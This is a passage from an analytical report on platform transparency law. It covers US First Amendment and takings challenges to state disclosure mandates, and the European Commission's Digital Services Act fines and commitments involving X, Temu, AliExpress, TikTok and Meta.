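New York modelled its Stop Hiding Hate Act closely on California's law, and X sued again, this time unsuccessfully. Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026, ruling that "the First Amendment poses no obstacle" because the law only requires companies to speak truthfully about what they offer (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation*, 2026).

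The two results are hard to reconcile. "Our rules do not define disinformation" is a fact about a service that customers may want to know, but it also answers a political question, and a company that gives that answer can expect criticism from one side or the other. The Ninth Circuit gave more weight to the political nature of the disclosure, while Cronan gave more weight to customers' interest in the information.

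An appeal from Cronan's ruling would go to the Second Circuit, which has taken a position closer to New York's. In *Volokh v James* (2025), it treated a neutral requirement to disclose moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech.

### The pricing label

New York's pricing law requires a short notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that the notice was compelled speech. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed *National Retail Federation v James*, holding that the notice reasonably served the state's interest in helping consumers understand how sellers set prices, according to *Court rejects retailers’ bid to block New York surveillance pricing law* (Dabo, 2025).

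The federation appealed to the Second Circuit, and New York filed its *Brief for Appellee* (2026) in February. In its *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports the retailers, calls the label "ominous" and argues that Rakoff chose the wrong level of review and that New York had shown no harm to the public. The second objection depends on the first, because the *Zauderer* test requires much less proof than stricter tests.

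Retailers would have a better case if the law made them label prices as personalised when they were not, because a notice that is false for some customers is not purely factual. Uber may be labelling some of its prices this way.

### What the results have in common

Courts tend to uphold laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about a transaction and to block laws that require them to describe their opinions on contested speech. This pattern fits the pricing label and California's reports well, but it fits two of the cases badly.

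| Case | What the company had to disclose | Did the duty single out political or contested speech? | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post v McManus* | The buyer and price of a political advertisement | Yes | Failed for newspapers |
| *Moody v NetChoice*, Florida | The reasons for each removal | No | Undecided |
| *X Corp v Bonta* | How it defines and handles hate speech, disinformation and similar content | Yes | Failed |
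| X's challenge to New York's law | Much the same as in California | Yes | Survived in the trial court |
| *National Retail Federation v James* | That an algorithm used personal data to set the price | No | Survived in the trial court |

The price of an advertisement is a plain fact, but Maryland lost because its disclosure law covered only political advertisements and put the duty on newspapers. An archive of all advertisements, like the DSA's, would avoid the first problem. New York's requirement for moderation reports survived even though the reports concern contested speech, so the outcome can also depend on where a company sues.

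Health warnings are a further test because they can concern a company's own product and still be controversial. In November 2025, a federal judge in Colorado applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring social media companies to tell minors about health effects, and blocked it (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). Unlike a price label, which records what a seller did, these warnings present one side of a scientific dispute.

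### Minnesota's disclosure law

Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires much more than a label. Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires a platform to explain how it assesses the quality of content and how much weight that assessment has in its ranking relative to other signals. A platform that treats replies as a sign of quality would have to explain how much they count compared with likes, though the law does not clearly require it to disclose the numerical weight. The platform must also publish detailed usage statistics and describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, along with certain results.

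The law was due to take effect in July 2025. MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law* reports that NetChoice sued and the state agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until Judge Nancy Brasel decides whether to block it. MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026) reports that she had not ruled by 29 April 2026. That July, in the warning-label case before the same judge, NetChoice cited many rulings on social media laws but none on this one, so the decision was probably still pending. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* adds a duty for platforms to explain, from July 2027, how they estimate users' ages.

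Parts of the law require only facts, such as how many invitations a user may send in an hour. The rule on notifications alone requires 144 figures: counts at eight levels of use, for the whole day and for each hour from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., with urgent and other notifications listed separately. These figures are easy to compute and have nothing to do with politics, so they should pass the *Zauderer* test if the court accepts that they are commercial speech.

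The duty to explain how a platform judges quality is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because calling a post low quality is an editorial judgment. NetChoice compares this duty to making a newspaper reveal how it makes editorial decisions. Minnesota can answer that its law names no political topic, and that a company can truthfully write "we predict which videos people will finish" without taking a side.

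The state can also cite *X.AI v Bonta*, a March 2026 ruling by a federal court in California on a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, the court treated these summaries as commercial speech because users need the information to choose a service.

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court did not settle whether every feed is expression. The Ninth Circuit noted in 2025 that the limits remained open, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* recounts. While that question is open, a platform that says its feed simply reflects what users want makes it harder to call the ranking an editorial opinion.

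The rule on experiments addresses a real complaint by Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, that companies have tested addictive algorithms on residents "effectively in secret", according to the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*. The results are facts, but a large platform runs many experiments, and publishing them could give rivals years of costly research. This part of the law is the most open to objections about burden and property.

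### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. NetChoice (2025) argues that Minnesota's law takes its members' trade secrets in this way.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), about safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that the outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

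- Before October 1972 the law did not guarantee secrecy, so disclosure took nothing.
- From then until September 1978 it let companies mark trade secrets as confidential, so disclosure could be a taking.
- After that it warned companies that the agency might disclose data, and Monsanto accepted this in return for permission to sell pesticides.

A platform that designs a new ranking system today knows about Minnesota's law, as Monsanto knew the rules after 1978. But a social network needs no licence to operate, so it gets no comparable benefit in exchange for disclosure. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as such a benefit. In 2002, a federal appeals court also sided with tobacco companies, blocking a Massachusetts law that required ingredient lists for each brand and allowed the state to publish them.

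A disclosure can sometimes go ahead even if it is a taking. Monsanto could not prevent disclosure and had to claim compensation afterwards. A state might owe little for publishing a single ranking weight, but it could owe far more for publishing experiment results and trained models.

### Arguments among scholars

Robert Post argues in *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015) that courts protect commercial speech because its audience needs information to make decisions. On that view, requiring a seller to disclose a relevant fact usually serves the First Amendment's purpose.

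Eric Goldman argues in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) that the danger of transparency mandates lies in enforcement. To check whether a platform described its moderation accurately, an official has to examine individual decisions and internal documents, and can start with companies whose politics the official dislikes. There is some basis for this concern, since Texas's attorney general demanded documents about Twitter's moderation days after the company banned Donald Trump in January 2021. Daphne Keller, who favours transparency in principle, raises similar concerns in *Platform Transparency and the First Amendment* (2023).

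Goldman's objection is strongest when a disclosure duty is vague. An investigator can check a pricing label against the seller's pricing records, but checking a company's account of how it judges "quality" could require reading its moderators' messages.

Evidence about whether disclosures work also matters more under the stricter tests. A notice that nobody reads is hard to defend under strict scrutiny, whereas *Zauderer* requires only a reasonable connection to the state's aim. NetChoice cites Ben-Shahar's criticism of mandated disclosure in arguing that Minnesota's health warnings are badly tailored.

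### Which designs look safest

Public labels have the best record in court, as long as they state a simple fact about the seller's own product. Courts have upheld calorie counts on menus and country-of-origin labels on meat, for example. However, few useful facts about a platform's feed are short enough to fit on a label.

Confidential reports to a regulator largely avoid the property problem because they don't make the secret public, but they are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their main donors to the attorney general, although the state did not intend to publish the names. Confidentiality also doesn't address Goldman's worry that the official who receives the report might misuse it.

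Researcher-access laws require a company to hand over existing records, not to compose an opinion about them. They seem less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than laws requiring public explanations of moderation, particularly if they cover all topics and keep trade secrets in a secure system. Some risk remains, however. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, a federal court treated a New York City law that made delivery apps share customers' data with restaurants as a regulation of commercial speech, so handing data to a third party can also count as speech. The proposed federal act would at least have a science agency choose the research projects, which would leave less room for an attorney general to act on a grudge against a company.

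## How the European Commission has enforced the rules

By early December 2026, the European Commission had fined three companies a total of €870 million under the DSA and had made companies' commitments legally binding four times. Only the Commission can enforce the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

### The path of a case

The European Commission fined X just under two years after opening formal proceedings. Its decision sets out most of the steps in the case, and other cases follow the same order.

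| Step | What happens | Date in X's case |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission questions the company | 12 October 2023 |
| Formal proceedings | It names the articles that the company may have broken | 18 December 2023 |
| Preliminary findings | It sets out the suspected breaches and its evidence | 12 July 2024 |
| Reply | The company inspects the case file and answers | 26 September 2024 |
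| Non-compliance decision | The Commission finds a breach, orders the company to end it and can impose a fine | 5 December 2025 |
| Action plan | The company proposes remedies, which the Commission accepts or rejects | Accepted 15 July 2026 |

Before the Commission makes its final decision, a company can offer commitments to change its practices. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and the company avoids a fine for the practices they cover. The Commission can still fine a company that breaks its commitments.

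A company needs an action plan only if it has broken one of the extra duties for very large platforms. The plan must include an independent audit of the remedies. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

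If the company misses a deadline or its remedies fall short, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Blocking a platform is much harder, because a court has to be involved and, according to Peers, the platform must have refused to remove illegal content.

A company can challenge the decision before the EU General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Until the court rules, the company must either pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee.

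### Fines and commitments so far

The European Commission keeps a public list of its enforcement steps. The table adds to it the newest settlement, described in the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

| Date | Company | Outcome | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | TikTok | Commitments | Rewards for watching videos | 34, 35 |
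| 18 June 2025 | AliExpress | Commitments | Researchers' access and other duties | Several, including 40(12) |
| 5 December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Blue checkmark, advertisement archive, researchers' access | 25, 39, 40(12) |
| 5 December 2025 | TikTok | Commitments | Advertisement archive | 39 |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Risk assessment | 34 |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Assessing and reducing risks from illegal products | 34, 35 |
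| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Commitments | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | 16, 20 |

The earliest of these cases was also the fastest, taking 105 days. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose emergency measures against TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and made a binding promise in August not to bring them back. The case concerned a single feature, which TikTok was willing to give up.

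AliExpress settled only part of its case. The Commission continued to investigate how the marketplace handled unsafe and counterfeit goods, and fined it 13 months after accepting its commitments. The fine covers conduct until at least June 2025. Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* that AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect the company's improvements. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit an action plan, and in early November the Commission's list did not yet include a decision on one.

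### The blue checkmark and the fine on X

The decision against X covered its advertisement archive and researchers' access to public data, but the largest part of the fine was for the blue checkmark beside users' names, which the Commission considered a deceptive design under Article 25.

Under its old rules, Twitter confirmed who was behind an account before giving it a checkmark. X kept the symbol and the word "verified" but gave them to paying subscribers, including anonymous ones. Fabbri notes that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account, which the Commission considered too little time to verify anyone's identity. A user who saw a checkmark beside a bank's name could therefore wrongly think that X had confirmed the account was the bank's.

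X replied that users knew what the new checkmark meant. Between May and September 2025, it also showed a banner explaining the symbol. X said users had seen the banner more than 90 million times. The European Commission answered that each user saw it only once and that the misleading design stayed in place afterwards.

The Commission divided the fine into three:

- €45 million for the checkmark, which it considered the most serious breach because it deceived users directly
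- €35 million for the advertisement archive
- €40 million for researchers' access, partly because obstructing research also makes systemic risks harder to supervise.

In setting the fine, the Commission considered X's large audience, the need to deter other companies and the length of the breaches, which had each lasted at least 27 months. X argued that the articles were vague and too new to justify any fine. The Commission rejected this argument but lowered the fine because the law was new, a reduction that later offenders are unlikely to get. It gave no formula, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

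The Commission addressed the decision to X's Irish company, two American parent companies and Elon Musk personally. It made them jointly and severally liable, so it can collect the whole fine from any of them. Its reasoning comes from competition law, which treats companies under common control as a single economic unit. Musk neither asked to see the case file nor replied to the preliminary findings.

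### What X has changed

When the Commission fined X, the company had made no material changes to its archive or its rules for researchers. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the action plan of July 2026, so its changes to both are still mostly promised rather than made.

The Commission set an earlier deadline for the checkmark, giving X 90 working days, until spring 2026, to end the deception. It told X to stop calling users verified without a reliable check, explain the symbol more prominently and stop misleadingly boosting subscribers' posts. The Commission's list shows no periodic penalty against X up to 6 November. X may have complied, or the Commission may still be assessing X's changes.

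In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, covering its recommender systems and its chatbot, Grok. The part of the original case about systemic risk was still open.

### Challenges in court

Companies have so far lost every decided challenge to their designation as very large platforms. The EU General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025, Amazon that November and Stripchat in October 2026, according to Peers. Stripchat had continued its case after the Commission took it off the list. Zalando and Amazon have appealed to the Court of Justice, and cases by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos are pending. A platform that avoids designation is not bound by the duties behind all three fines, apart from the ban on manipulative design.

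杨 reports in *美国政府支持马斯克，寻求加入X与欧盟1.2亿欧元罚款诉讼，指责欧盟监管越权* that X and Musk brought the first court challenges to a DSA fine in February 2026. On 24 September the United States applied to join both cases on their side. The EU General Court will allow this only if the United States can show an interest in the result. An earlier American attempt to join Apple's case over a €13 billion Irish tax bill failed.

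The American objection concerns who has to pay. The US Department of Justice argues in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that the Commission reached beyond its territory and ignored the "corporate veil", the principle that a company's owners are generally not responsible for what the company does. In its view, the Commission brought in Musk as a private individual, along with American businesses that have nothing to do with X.

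This argument is stronger for Musk than for the parent companies. EU courts presume that a company controls a subsidiary it owns outright, and each parent in X's chain owned 100% of the company below it. Musk is a majority shareholder, so the Commission had to argue that he controls the group in practice. If the court removed him from the decision, the findings on X's three breaches could still stand.

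Under the Commission's approach, the turnover of every business Musk controls can count towards the maximum fine, although the decision does not make Tesla or SpaceX liable for the fine imposed. The court's view of the single economic unit could therefore affect much larger fines later.

### From missing information to harmful design

The Commission's decisions on X and on TikTok's archive dealt with information the companies should have provided. The later fines and most of the 2026 preliminary findings deal with what platforms did about the risks they create. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an analysis for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) sees the platforms' own risk assessments becoming a central enforcement tool.

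Temu was the first platform that the Commission fined for a poor risk assessment. It had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommender system promoted illegal products. For example, a system that rewards clicks may show a dangerous toy to more parents if the toy attracts many clicks, which general figures about online shopping would not reveal.

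The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026. Temu must examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods and whether sellers use its promotional features to push them. It must also measure how well its safeguards work and produce an interim risk assessment within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

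The Commission is also challenging features that keep people on social media. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design is addictive, and in July it did the same for Facebook and Instagram. The features at issue on Meta's apps are infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). Other findings against TikTok concern children's accounts. Children can make their accounts public, and TikTok may then recommend their videos to people they have not accepted as followers.

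On 6 November the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed may lead children and vulnerable users into a "rabbit hole" of harmful videos. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

The newest findings, from 3 December, concern scams. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements received billions of views on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Many used faked images of public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. The Commission suspects that Meta did not properly assess such tactics and did too little to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk. It suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities and share warnings with banks.

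Cases about addictive design are harder to prove than the transparency case against X. Anyone can time a search of an advertisement archive, but showing that a feed is addictive requires evidence about its effects on people. A video site can argue that its users scroll for two hours because they enjoy the videos. Because the DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, the Commission has to show that there was a risk and that the platform's response was inadequate, but it does not have to prove that a particular teenager was harmed.

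This difficulty probably explains the order of the results as much as a change of priorities does. The Commission's first investigation of TikTok already covered addictive design when it opened in February 2024, 15 months before the Commission issued findings on TikTok's archive.

### Where the evidence came from

The Commission built its case against X mainly from the company's answers, interviews, outside studies and its own tests of X's tools. Because X's advertisement archive was public, researchers could compare it with advertisements that users had seen, which helped to prove that the archive was faulty.

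X cited its audit report as proof that the law allowed different interpretations. The Commission replied that it takes audits into account but is not bound by them, especially when the auditor has given no conclusion on the duty under investigation.

Risk reports have been more useful. In the scam case, the Commission compared Meta's first four annual reports and found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged even though the company had identified it. Because Meta had recorded the risk in its own reports, it could hardly claim not to have known about it. The Commission also used public evidence and complaints passed on by regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria.

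The Commission took a similar approach in its April 2026 preliminary findings on children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. It called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence of how many children use its apps. Independent research can therefore count against a platform even if the researchers never saw its internal data.

Evidence for most of these cases cannot have come from vetted researchers' access to platform data, because coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026. That access may prove most useful in disputes over design, where independent researchers could check how the Commission interprets viewing histories and the results of platforms' own experiments.

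### Slow cases, closed files and modest fines

The Commission fined Temu 19 months after opening proceedings, X after almost 24 months and AliExpress after 28 months. Its case against Meta over scams had already lasted 31 months when it issued preliminary findings. During a case this long, the product under investigation can be discontinued and several elections can take place.

Letting X defend itself accounts for little of the delay. The Commission twice extended X's deadline for replying to the preliminary findings, from 9 August to 26 September 2024. It then took more than 14 months to reach a decision. In February 2025 X asked for prompt feedback on its arguments, and the Commission answered that it was still examining them. The Commission later had to ask more questions because X's ownership changed, but that does not explain the whole gap.

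Access to the case file has also drawn complaints. X received the documents cited in the preliminary findings, but only its outside advisers could see the complete file, and only for five working days in a room at the Commission. X said that this restricted its defence. The Commission answered that the procedure protects confidential information, that the advisers had not asked for more time and that X's requests for further documents were too broad. It still released 33 more documents and admitted that a clerical error had delayed another.

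The public had no access to the file and at first could not read the decision either. A Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in late January 2026. The Commission published it in May, as MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports, more than five months after adopting it. Other platforms and researchers needed the decision's explanation of Article 40(12) long before then.

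Fabbri suspects that this secrecy comes more from the habits of competition cases than from a real risk of exposing business secrets. The Commission has good reason to protect confidential data and the people it interviews, but this does not justify withholding its legal reasoning for months when it could publish that part first.

The size of the fines is harder to judge because the Commission blacked out X's turnover in the decision. It did say that the three fines, which total €120 million, came to no more than 6% of the turnover of X Holdings, one of the parent companies, so X Holdings' annual turnover must be at least €2 billion. If it were exactly €2 billion, a periodic penalty could reach about €274,000 a day and would take more than 14 months to add up to another €120 million.

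The Commission called X's fine a "relatively small proportion" of turnover but still a sufficient deterrent. It noted that X could have gained from selling checkmarks, avoiding scrutiny of its advertising and charging researchers for data, but did not estimate how much. Without an estimate, outsiders cannot check whether breaking the rules was profitable. An order to redesign its feed could cost a platform far more than any fine so far.

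### The charge of censorship

After the X decision, Musk called for the EU to be abolished, and several US officials described the fine as an attack on American technology companies, according to Slaughter and May. Trump administration officials have also criticised the DSA as online censorship. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that the Commission enforces them objectively (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Regnier did not expect the case to affect trade talks with Washington.

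Two Chinese companies, AliExpress and Temu, account for 86% of the Commission's total fines, contrary to the claim that it fines only American companies. Their share could fall quickly, because Meta now faces several sets of preliminary findings, each of which could lead to a fine.

Censorship is also a poor description of the X fine. The Commission objected to a misleading symbol, an archive that people could barely search and obstacles to research. It did not order X to remove any posts, and X can comply with all three parts of the decision without changing its rules on what users may say.

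Cases about systemic risk raise a more serious question of free speech. A platform that fears a fine for showing harmful material may also suppress lawful posts, and outsiders may never notice. This danger is greater when a platform is told to recommend fewer videos on a particular subject than when it has to switch off autoplay or verify advertisers, which treats all opinions alike. In a final decision on TikTok's For You feed, the Commission would have to explain how the company can reduce the risk to teenagers shown one extreme diet video after another without hiding lawful videos about food and health from everyone else.
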